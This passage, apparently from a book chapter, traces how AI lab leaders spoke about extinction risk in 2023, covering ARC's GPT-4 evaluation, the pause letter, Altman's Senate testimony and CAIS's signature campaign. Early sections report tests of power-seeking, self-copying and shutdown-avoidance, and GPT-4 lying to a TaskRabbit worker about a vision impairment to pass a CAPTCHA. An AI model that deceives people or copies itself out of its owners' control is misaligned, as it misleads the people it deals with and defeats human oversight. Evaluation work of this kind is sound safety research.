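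The test most relevant to the extinction argument was about power-seeking, a system's tendency to acquire money, computing power or influence because they help with almost any goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, connected early versions of GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program, starting on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself to other machines and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included phishing a particular person, hiding traces on the server and hiring people online.

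ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at all this, though the best-known episode makes it sound more capable. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The model produced a lie suited to the situation, but as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, ARC's full account shows that a human had suggested and set up much of the scheme.

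The negative result was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because ARC tested an earlier and probably weaker model than the one OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the test tasks), which might have improved its performance. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version. Later results suggest that the conclusion was still right. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that a successor failed in all 100 trials of a similar set of tasks, though it completed some of the steps.

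Anthropic also had evidence of this kind, because the ARC team, which later became the independent organisation METR, had tested Claude as well as GPT-4. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) announced this three days after GPT-4's release. If the two companies' leaders became more afraid of extinction that spring, the tests were not an obvious reason. They would have had to reason from how fast the models were improving and from the older argument for expecting AI to seek power, which Altman had made in 2015 and which also appears in GPT-4's system card.

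In mid-March, after the release, Altman told ABC News that people should be happy OpenAI was a little scared of its own technology, and he spoke of disinformation and cyberattacks. On his podcast later that month, Lex Fridman asked him about the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Altman answered that there was some chance of this and that people had to acknowledge it, or they would not put enough effort into preventing it. Both there and at StrictlyVC, he spoke of the worst case alone and in reply to a question, so he evidently did not need other chief executives to join him to discuss it publicly.

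### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

On 22 March, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had used an early version of GPT-4 before its public release, and they concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. This went much further than OpenAI had in its own report. One of the thirteen was Eric Horvitz, whose worry about losing control of superintelligent systems had appeared in the 2015 research agenda.

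The team invented unusual tasks because they thought GPT-4 might have seen the answers to standard tests in training. They asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code in a language meant for scientific diagrams. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs out in a grid on the book and resting the laptop on top. The paper also reports failures, particularly at arithmetic and at problems that require planning several steps ahead.

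Other researchers objected that nobody could check the results, because the team had used a version of the model that outsiders could not get. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training data except that it mixed publicly available and licensed material, so outsiders could not tell how new the odd tasks were to the model. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" itself called its approach subjective and informal. Microsoft had also invested billions in OpenAI, and some critics regarded the paper as publicity presented as science. "AGI" also has no agreed threshold, and someone who requires a system to learn from experience, which GPT-4 did not, would reject the title.

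The paper contained little new about the dangers of AI. It probably mattered more because it lent credibility to the idea that AGI might be near, and the pause letter cited it within days.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control over civilisation, but did not use the word extinction. It quoted Altman's sentence from February about independent review and limits on computing power, and said the time for this had come.

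More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, best known for generating images, was one of the few heads of an AI company to sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

Altman's complaint about technical nuance had some substance. The letter set its limit at GPT-4 but did not say how to measure whether another model was "more powerful". The institute later proposed the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure, but this was harder to apply because OpenAI had just decided to keep GPT-4's training computation secret for competitive and safety reasons. Others criticized the proposed pause. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, and Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. The AI ethics researcher Timnit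 Gebru and others complained that the letter amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of harms that were already happening.

A letter like this tests conviction in a way that a bare warning cannot, because it asks for something. Suppose a lab leader signs only if he expects the pause to be worth more than it costs him:

p × r × V > c

Here p is his probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk he thinks the pause would remove, V is the value he puts on avoiding the catastrophe, and c is how much he would lose from the pause. If signing a text commits him to nothing, c is close to zero and he can sign with almost any p. A signature suggests that he takes the danger seriously when c is large.

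A refusal to sign is harder to interpret. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the pause. He signs if p × r is above 0.001, where p is the chance of catastrophe and r is the share of that risk the pause would remove. If he puts p at 10 per cent but r at only half a per cent, he gets 0.0005 and refuses. Someone who put p at 1 per cent but thought the pause would remove most of the risk would sign. Altman's and Gates's objections were both about r, and so is the common argument that a less careful rival would use the time to catch up. Many signatures are also weak evidence of the signer's views, because signers such as Wozniak had no large model to stop training.

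It is also unclear how much the pause would have hurt OpenAI. In April Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and added, "We are not and won't for some time." If that was true, a six-month halt to training larger models would not have interrupted any such work. The remaining drawbacks would have been less direct, such as accepting that outsiders could decide when his company trains a model, or being unable to change his mind if Google moved faster than expected.

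Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI privately asked forecasters with good track records what would reduce the risk of a race that lowered safety standards. One of their answers was to delay the release by another six months. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, although Ryan Lowe of its alignment team told reporters that the fine-tuning in that period was also meant to make the model easier to use (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI released the model without the further delay. Altman's case for gradual release gives a sincere reason for going ahead, because a longer delay would have left the public less time to get used to each new system. Releasing the model then was also the better commercial decision, because Google was about to open its own chatbot to the public.

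## May 2023 from Hinton's resignation to the Downing Street meeting

Governments set most of the dates on which the lab leaders spoke about AI risk in May 2023, scheduling four of the seven events in the table below. Geoffrey Hinton and the New York Times chose the date of the first event, OpenAI chose the date of another, and CAIS decided when to publish the extinction statement.

| Date | Days since previous event | Speaker | Setting | Wording | Who set the date |
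|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | – | Geoffrey Hinton | New York Times interview on leaving Google | Hard to stop "bad actors" | Hinton and the newspaper |
| 4 May | 3 | US officials, after meeting Altman, Amodei and two other chief executives | White House | Risks to safety, security, rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values | US government |
| 16 May | 12 | Altman | Senate subcommittee hearing | "significant harm to the world" | US Senate |
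| 22 May | 6 | Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever | Post on OpenAI's website | "existential risk" | OpenAI |
| 24 May | 2 | Rishi Sunak with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Downing Street, joint statement | "existential threats" | UK government |
| 26 May | 2 | Sunak, after meeting Sundar Pichai of Google | Government offices in Darlington | Opportunities for growth in the industry | UK government |
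| 30 May | 4 | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of others | CAIS website | "risk of extinction" | CAIS |

The cluster is much weaker without the four government dates. The three remaining events are 21 and 8 days apart, and the first concerns a scientist who ran no lab. The governments, like everyone else, were reacting to ChatGPT. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying that the Senate hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Several people can speak in the same few weeks because they share a schedule of events, even if none of them has changed his mind or copied another. The schedule doesn't explain their wording, which varied considerably between settings.

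### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's research on neural networks underlies modern language models. He had worked part-time at Google for a decade and resigned the week before the interview, according to Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, then 75, regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. Systems pick up unexpected behaviour from the data they learn from, and he also feared that later ones could threaten humanity, particularly once people let them run the code they write.

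He also said that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more data, he began to suspect that in some ways these systems already worked better than the brain. Anyone at a frontier lab could have seen the evidence that changed his mind. Legg had presumably expected something like this for years.

But Hinton kept his worry largely to himself for months after he changed his mind, out of consideration for Google, his employer. He did not sign the pause letter in March because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. After the interview appeared, he tweeted that he had resigned so that he could talk freely about the dangers, not to attack Google. Hassabis also worked for Google, which may be part of the reason he had said so little about extinction, though he ran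 his own division and had been freer than most Google staff to speak about risk.

It is hard to tell whether Hinton influenced the three chief executives. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had been his student in Toronto and signed the post on superintelligence three weeks after Hinton resigned. But OpenAI had already been writing about existential risk for months. Hinton probably had more influence on scientists and officials who had dismissed the subject, making them more likely to take seriously a lab leader who raised it.

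### The White House guest list

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of four American companies, and President Biden dropped by. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. It does not list Hassabis, although Roose wrote that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all met Biden and Harris that month.

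The official list is more likely to be right about 4 May. It leaves out Biden, so it doesn't cover everyone who was there, but officials referred to four chief executives and named four. Pichai ran the company that owned Hassabis's lab, so there was little reason to invite both. Roose may have confused the meeting with the one in London, or known of another that month. If he was mistaken, the Downing Street meeting was the only one that month to bring the three men together. It took place six days before the extinction statement appeared.

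The White House also left out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Fortune (2023) found this striking, since he had said "A.I." more than 20 times in his opening presentation on an earnings call the week before. One can infer slightly less from Meta's missing signatures on 30 May because officials had invited some other companies, but not Meta, to discuss risk. LeCun's open scepticism is still the simpler explanation for their absence.

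The readout lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction. The discussion covered openness about AI systems, ways of testing them and security against attackers. Officials wrote the readout, so it is weak evidence of what Altman and Amodei told them.

### Altman before the Senate

The Senate hearing on 16 May is much better documented, because a transcript exists. A subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses: Altman, the only head of a frontier lab; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neuroscience who had long criticised the methods behind language models. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said that perhaps his biggest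 nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

When the questions began, Blumenthal read out a sentence Altman wrote in 2015 about superhuman machine intelligence and the continued existence of humanity. He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs", and asked what his biggest nightmare was. The post it came from is about machines that kill people and has little to do with employment, but Altman neither corrected him nor named a nightmare. He replied that GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people should think of it as "a tool, not a creature".

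Blumenthal put the jobs question to the other two witnesses. After answering, Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman had never told them what was, and that it was "germane to find out". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said that this could happen in many ways, and that it was why he and his colleagues had started the company. He ended by saying that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", the line that newspapers quoted.

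Later John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us". He asked them to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, safety standards, and independent audits. He said the standards should focus on the scenario Kennedy had described, and gave the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".

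This was the closest Altman came to discussing extinction that day. Kennedy had asked everyone to take the premise for granted, so Altman could answer without saying how likely he thought it was. But he could have chosen a less alarming example than a model that copies itself out of its owner's control, which is a central step in the argument that AI could kill everyone. ARC had tested GPT-4 for this ability before OpenAI released it.

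His prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was milder. It discusses disinformation, privacy, children's safety, cybersecurity and jobs at length, and uses neither "extinction" nor "existential". It mentions ARC's work only as an evaluation of GPT-4's ability "to carry out certain autonomous actions", which a senator would probably not have recognised as a test for escape. Its strongest phrase describes capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security".

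In his last remarks on the subject, Altman said it was appropriate that the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks. He added that more capable systems were "maybe not, not super far" away and that people should also discuss how to confront the challenges they would bring. Marcus noted that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks".

### Why he did not say extinction

Speaking for himself under oath, Altman avoided the word "extinction". Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that used it, alongside hundreds of other people. Taken by themselves, these two facts suggest that he would say something as part of a group that he would not say on his own.

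Blumenthal's mistake about jobs explains Altman's first answer but little else. Marcus gave him a second chance to answer in front of the whole subcommittee, and Kennedy explicitly raised the possibility of everyone dying. OpenAI's website gives 22 June as the submission date for Altman's written testimony, but in it he refers to meeting the president "earlier this month", so he must have written it in May. He almost certainly chose its wording before any senator questioned him.

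Legal caution is more plausible. Lindsey Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its product harmed him, and Hawley suggested creating a right for anyone to sue AI companies. Lawyers could quote a chief executive who had testified that his industry could kill everybody. The oath was no reason for silence, because an alarming statement is punishable only if it is false. But Altman's 2015 sentence was already in the record, and six days after the hearing he used the phrase "existential risk" in a post under OpenAI's name, which lawyers could also quote. Caution might still affect an unscripted answer more than a post that colleagues had time to edit.

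The audience is probably a better explanation. Marcus's prompt was nearly the same question Altman had answered with "lights out for all of us" at a venture capital event in January. No other chief executive stood beside him on either occasion, so having peers beside him can't explain why he was franker in January. The senators wanted to know about elections, copyright, local news and privacy. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a summary of the day from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, highlights election integrity and company liability in its headline. Altman also wanted the senators to create a new agency, and he may have thought they would be more likely to do so if he sounded measured.

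That would be a tactical choice, which either a sincere or a calculating man might make. It fits poorly with the marketing explanation, that Altman warned of extinction to make his products seem powerful, because he used the hearing, his largest stage so far, to tell people that GPT-4 was a tool. It fits better with a subtler company-interest explanation, that he wanted enough concern to get a licensing agency but not enough to get a ban. However, there was little chance of the senators at the hearing pushing for a ban. Blumenthal compared a moratorium to sticking one's head in the sand, and Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause.

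It is also possible that "significant harm to the world" simply described his fears accurately. In January his more immediate worry had been misuse. Someone who fears several disasters, with extinction the worst but perhaps not the most likely, might well choose a phrase that covers them all.

Altman may have been blunter in private. Blumenthal thanked him for meeting senators privately, and said near the end of the hearing that he believed Altman cared "deeply and intensely". Booker had also met with him. If Altman told them in private what he left out in public, he was doing what Hendrycks later described as common among industry leaders, but none of the senators disclosed what he told them. Marcus volunteered that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting next to him. The remark carries some weight because Marcus was not an ally of Altman's, but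 people are not very good at judging sincerity by sight.

### The licensing proposal

Most newspaper readers saw Altman's testimony presented as a request for regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) led with his view that government intervention would be critical, and described his proposal for a US or global agency that could grant and revoke licences. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

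Under the proposal, a company would need a licence to develop or release any model above a threshold. When Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define the threshold, he offered two methods. The easier one was to base it on the computing power that goes into a model, and adjust the limit as algorithms become more efficient. Altman preferred to use a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. He said that exempting models below the threshold would protect start-ups, academic researchers and open-source projects.

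Altman told Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for models approaching AGI, not for what models could do today. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Ossoff. If persuasion is one of the tests, GPT-4 might already have needed a licence, since Altman had told Hawley earlier in the hearing that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. He was thinking aloud at Ossoff's request, so the inconsistency may not mean much, but it shows how much would depend on where officials set the threshold.

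The threshold also matters to the charge of regulatory capture. If the tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a lab with an income of $1 billion would spend 2 per cent of it on compliance, and a challenger with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Most start-ups would be far below the threshold and pay nothing, so the burden would be heaviest for the few trying to catch up with OpenAI.

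Marcus raised this risk himself, warning of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman had just told Peter Welch of Vermont that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But when Booker asked about the concentration of power, Altman said that having only a few companies at the frontier had some benefits, since governments would have fewer to watch. This is a respectable safety argument, but it also suits established companies very well.

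Other evidence points away from capture. Altman had proposed much the same programme on his blog in 2015, before OpenAI existed. He testified that he held no equity in the company, which removes the most direct financial motive, though not the wish to see it win. IBM, a large company that might also have expected to gain from expensive rules, opposed a new agency. Montgomery wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI, which suited a firm that sold to businesses and had no popular chatbot. Each company favoured the kind of regulation it could most easily accept, so a convenient proposal doesn't show that the fear behind it was false.

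Hawley also asked about the pause letter. The rush transcript runs the reply into Hawley's lines, but it is plainly Altman's. Altman repeated, this time under oath, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and added that it had no plans to start within six months. He objected to a pause of fixed length, saying that what mattered was whether a model passed audits and safety standards before training. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it didn't understand and have to pause, but he gave no example of a finding that would require this.

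### "Governance of superintelligence"

On 22 May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on their own initiative. They defined superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used the phrase "existential risk" twice.

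The post has three parts. First, the leading labs would have to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Second, an international authority would inspect systems above a certain threshold, require audits and restrict their release. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the monitor of nuclear programmes that Altman had already mentioned to Durbin. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. Third, researchers would have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do.

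Some of this would have greatly harmed OpenAI's interests. A joint government project might have ended its independence. The effect of a limit on growth in capability would depend on whether it applied to every lab or only to the leader, which the three men left open. Suppose the leading lab has a capability of 100 and its rival 80, and neither may improve by more than 20 per cent a year. If both grow at the maximum rate, they stand at 120 and 96 after a year, and the rival cannot catch up unless the leader goes more slowly than the limit allows. If the limit applies only to the leader, the rival can close the gap. A limit on every lab would therefore protect whichever lab was ahead, which in May 2023 was probably OpenAI.

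They were less worried about existing products, whose risks, they wrote, seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. They thought it would be a mistake to water down the focus on superintelligence by applying similar standards to anything far weaker. Everything OpenAI was selling at the time would have faced the more lenient standards. But someone who believed that GPT-4 was fairly harmless and that its distant successors could end humanity would make the same distinction, and Altman had been saying roughly this since January.

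They also explained why OpenAI was building something they thought so dangerous. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought stopping everyone else from building it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which still might not work. Altman had made the second argument to Musk in 2015. That argument explains how he could keep training models while warning of the danger, but it would also excuse almost anything a lab wanted to do.

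### Downing Street

Two days later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) names only the companies, but Fox Business's *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together* identifies the guests as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The government text, published as a joint statement with the chief executives, describes their discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three men also agreed to work with the government's new AI model taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding.

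According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, this was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged such a threat. The statement doesn't record who raised it. The chief executives may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted Britain to lead on a subject Washington had left off its list. Altman and Amodei attended both meetings, 20 days apart, but only the British text mentions existential threats. The hosts probably account for much of that difference. When Sunak met Pichai on 26 May, his office's account, UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), referred to Britain's strengths in technology and opportunities for growth.

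Altman's wording became stronger over the second half of the month as more people joined him. He spoke of "significant harm" by himself, "existential risk" with two colleagues, "existential threats" with a prime minister and two rivals, and "extinction" with hundreds of others. "Existential" is a broader term than "extinction". He had been just as blunt by himself in January, which suggests that the occasion affected his wording more than having company did. The headline of *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023) presented the signed statement as chiefly his warning, although CAIS had published it and he had been more guarded before the Senate.

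Safety in numbers is a more plausible explanation for Hassabis and Amodei. In this chronology, they speak of existential danger only in joint statements, first with Sunak and then with CAIS. They may have been waiting for others to join them, or they may have had fewer invitations to speak, since no Senate committee had yet questioned either of them. By the time they signed the CAIS statement, Hinton had quit his job to talk about the danger and a head of government had acknowledged it, so they risked much less ridicule than Legg had in 2011.

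## How the one-sentence extinction statement gathered its signatures

CAIS's full extinction statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." In these 22 words, CAIS included no policy demand, probability or date, and described the risk without specifying how AI might kill everybody. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble on the CAIS website was more than twice as long.

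The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought more people would agree to a single sentence than to a longer letter. He later told Canada's Parliament that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI had been a "taboo topic", and that researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers.

Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. A the menu would also have reduced the number of signatures. If 90 per cent of the people CAIS wanted would accept any given proposal, and their objections to different proposals were unrelated, about 35 per cent would accept a list of ten (0.9¹⁰) and about 4 per cent a list of 30 (0.9³⁰). In practice the same people tend to object to many proposals, so the share would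 fall more slowly, but each addition gives somebody a reason to refuse. The pause letter in March contained a single large demand, which was enough to keep most lab leaders from signing.

CAIS also had to choose which dangers to compare AI with, and it left out climate change. Some commenters on *Statement on AI Extinction* thought this wise because the comparison might have drawn attacks from both left and right in the United States. Critics saw it as a sign of misplaced priorities. CAIS did not explain the omission in its announcement.

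### "Difficult to voice"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of advanced AI. CAIS hoped to overcome this obstacle and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

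Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when in fact many expressed concern in private. Suppose 100 researchers all worry about extinction, but each knows of only two others who do and may assume that the remaining 97 would laugh. If a newspaper prints all 100 names, they all discover their mistake at once. They also know that their colleagues have read the list, so they can bring up the subject at work without seeming to confess to something.

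The obstacle was mainly professional. In a press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so an ordinary person who said this in 2023 was in the majority. The taboo Krueger described applied to researchers, who depend on one another for jobs, funding and favourable reviews.

Kuran calls misrepresenting one's real opinion because of social pressure "preference falsification." Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, list it among scholars' explanations for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised people. The "coming-out" that Hendrycks described would be a small case of the same thing.

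"Falsification" is a little too strong a term for the three chief executives. It fits someone who tells his friends that AI could kill everyone but tells reporters that it is perfectly safe, not someone who rarely raises the subject. Altman came closest to it when he let Senator Blumenthal treat his 2015 sentence about human existence as a remark about jobs, but he had already spoken publicly of "lights out for all of us". "Coming-out" would describe Hassabis or Amodei better, if they had privately feared extinction for years.

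### Asking people in the right order

CAIS first showed the statement to a few eminent AI experts, including Hinton, according to Roose. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed. Hendrycks described his method in a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had kept track of what people in the field thought about AI safety, and had some sense of who would sign before any of their friends did, who would need two or three friends to sign first, and who would need seven. He approached them in that order "over the course of a month or so". He thought the campaign "would have completely failed" if he had emailed everybody at once.

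Hinton left Google about a month before 30 May, so CAIS was able, perhaps by luck, to approach the most famous scientist in the field just as he became free to sign.

The campaign also overlapped with that month's official meetings, so it is unclear whether Altman's language really hardened. If CAIS approached him early in the month, he may have agreed to the word "extinction" before he testified and chosen milder words for the senators. If it approached him later, he may have become more willing to use the word. Hendrycks gave no dates for individual signatures.

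He described his task as solving a collective action problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* usually illustrates such problems with climate change, traffic jams and overfishing, but collecting signatures is different. A researcher who hears that seven friends have signed has more reason to sign, whereas a fisherman who hears that seven others have stopped fishing has, if anything, more reason to go out, because there are more fish for him. Showing people who has already joined helps only when each person is willing to act as long as others do too.

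Early signers were also less exposed because CAIS collected the names privately and published them together, so nobody stood alone in public while others decided. If only three people had agreed, CAIS could have dropped the plan. Early signers had to trust Hendrycks not to publish an embarrassingly short list, but they needed less courage than someone who speaks out without knowing whether anyone will follow.

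### How thresholds work

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account of thresholds, which Kuran's model also uses. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He gives instigators a threshold of zero and people who would never join a threshold of 100 per cent.

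Suppose 100 people are in a square, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

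He put the process into an equation:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 per cent have joined at one step, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or lower will have joined by the next. The process stops when a step adds nobody, which happens when F(r) = r.

A simple model of a campaign like Hendrycks's has 20 potential signatories. Three will sign regardless of what others do, five will sign once they see three names, and 12 once they see seven. The table assumes that the organiser asks each person once and that a refusal is final.

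| How the organiser asks | Who signs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 at once, with no names visible | The three who need nobody | 3 |
| The three, then the five, then the 12 | Everybody | 20 |
| The same order, but one of the three is missing | The other two | 2 |
| The 12, then the three, then the five | The three and the five | 8 |
| The five, then the three, then the 12 | The three | 3 |

In the successful campaign, the total goes from 3 to 8 to 20. If one of the three initial signers drops out, the list has only two names, so neither the five people who need to see three names nor the 12 who need seven will sign. The average threshold in the group barely changes, from 4.95 to about 5.2, but the organiser ends up with two signatures instead of 20.

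Macy and Evtushenko state the general condition for everybody to join: for every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. With one initial signer missing, only two people have a threshold of 2 or lower, so the process stops there. The campaign could lose one of the five and still reach the 12, because seven names would remain, but it could not lose two.

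Hendrycks's claim about the mass email depends on people not reconsidering. If all 20 could watch the list grow and change their minds, a single email would bring in three signatures on the first day, eight by the second and 20 by the third. The email fails if recipients cannot see who else has signed, or if they never return to a request they have ignored or turned down. Eminent people get many requests and probably behave this way, so Hendrycks may well be right. But he was guessing about a campaign he did not run, and his account also makes him look skilled.

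The example exaggerates how fragile such campaigns are, because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is a person's threshold and L is the share who have already joined, both in per cent. The lower m is, the more randomly people behave. In the stalled campaign, two of the remaining 19 people have signed, so L is about 10.5. The five are waiting for three signatures, so their T is about 15.8. If m is 0.2, the less random of the two levels that Macy and Evtushenko mainly use, each of the five has about a 26 per cent chance of signing anyway. Ignoring withdrawals, the chance that at least one of them signs and supplies the missing third name is about 78 per cent. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness like this removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model. A real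 organiser can also telephone the waverers or find a replacement.

Hendrycks also described people responding to how many of their friends had signed, whereas the model uses the total number of signatories. Someone who needs seven friends to sign first might be unmoved by 40 signatures from philosophers and physicists he has never met. Granovetter recognised that who knows whom could matter more than people's preferences. For the head of a lab, the signatures that mattered may have been those of his own senior researchers, his former colleagues and the heads of the two rival labs.

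If each of three rivals will sign only when the other two do, no order of asking can work, because the first rival the organiser asks will see neither of the other names. The organiser would have to collect conditional promises ("I will if they will") and publish all three names together. CAIS collected signatures privately, which would have allowed this, although Hendrycks did not mention any such bargain.

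### Reasons for needing company

A person who signs only after seven friends have signed may have believed the statement all along but feared ridicule if they signed sooner. This fits Krueger's description of a taboo.

He may instead have been unsure until he saw that Hinton and Bengio took the risk seriously. In that case, his belief changed during the campaign, as beliefs do in an informational cascade.

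Or he may have been convinced and unafraid, but seen no point in signing a statement with only five signatures. Politicians and newspapers would ignore it, and he would have used up some of his influence for nothing. He would still have been willing to say the same thing alone if an interviewer asked. Altman had done so twice that winter, so if he did wait for others in May, this explanation, or caution on behalf of his company, fits better than a general fear of ridicule.

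Granovetter wrote that two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics, because a threshold combines all of a person's reasons for and against acting into one number. So even a complete record of the order in which people signed would not show whether the later signers had been hiding a belief, forming one, or waiting until their signature would be useful.

There is no record of the order in which people signed. When an interviewer jokingly asked Hendrycks who had signed last, he said that some of the top signatories "took a bit longer than I expected" but would not name them. A delay doesn't prove that someone had a high threshold for signing, since a chief executive might agree at once and then wait two weeks for lawyers to approve the statement.

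The order of names on the website doesn't reliably show who signed first, so we can't tell from it when Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed, though they appear third, fourth and fifth, after Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) evidently moved prominent people towards the top, regardless of when they signed. In a copy of its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) archived on 31 May, the computer scientist Dawn Song is sixth and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University is seventh. A later version lists the congressman Ted Lieu and Bill Gates between them.

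### Signatories and absentees

The list grew from more than 350 names at release to more than 500, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so few are likely to be fake.

Many people at the labs below the level of chief executive also signed. They included Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati at OpenAI; Legg and Lila Ibrahim at Google DeepMind; several of Anthropic's co-founders; and the people who led work at OpenAI and DeepMind on keeping AI systems under human control. Eric Horvitz and chief technology officer Kevin Scott signed from Microsoft. Mostaque of Stability AI, who had also signed the pause letter, and Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection, signed too.

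CAIS sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman, who came from business, under "Other Notable Figures". If scientists were the most worried about seeming foolish to other scientists, Altman had less reason to worry than Hassabis or Amodei.

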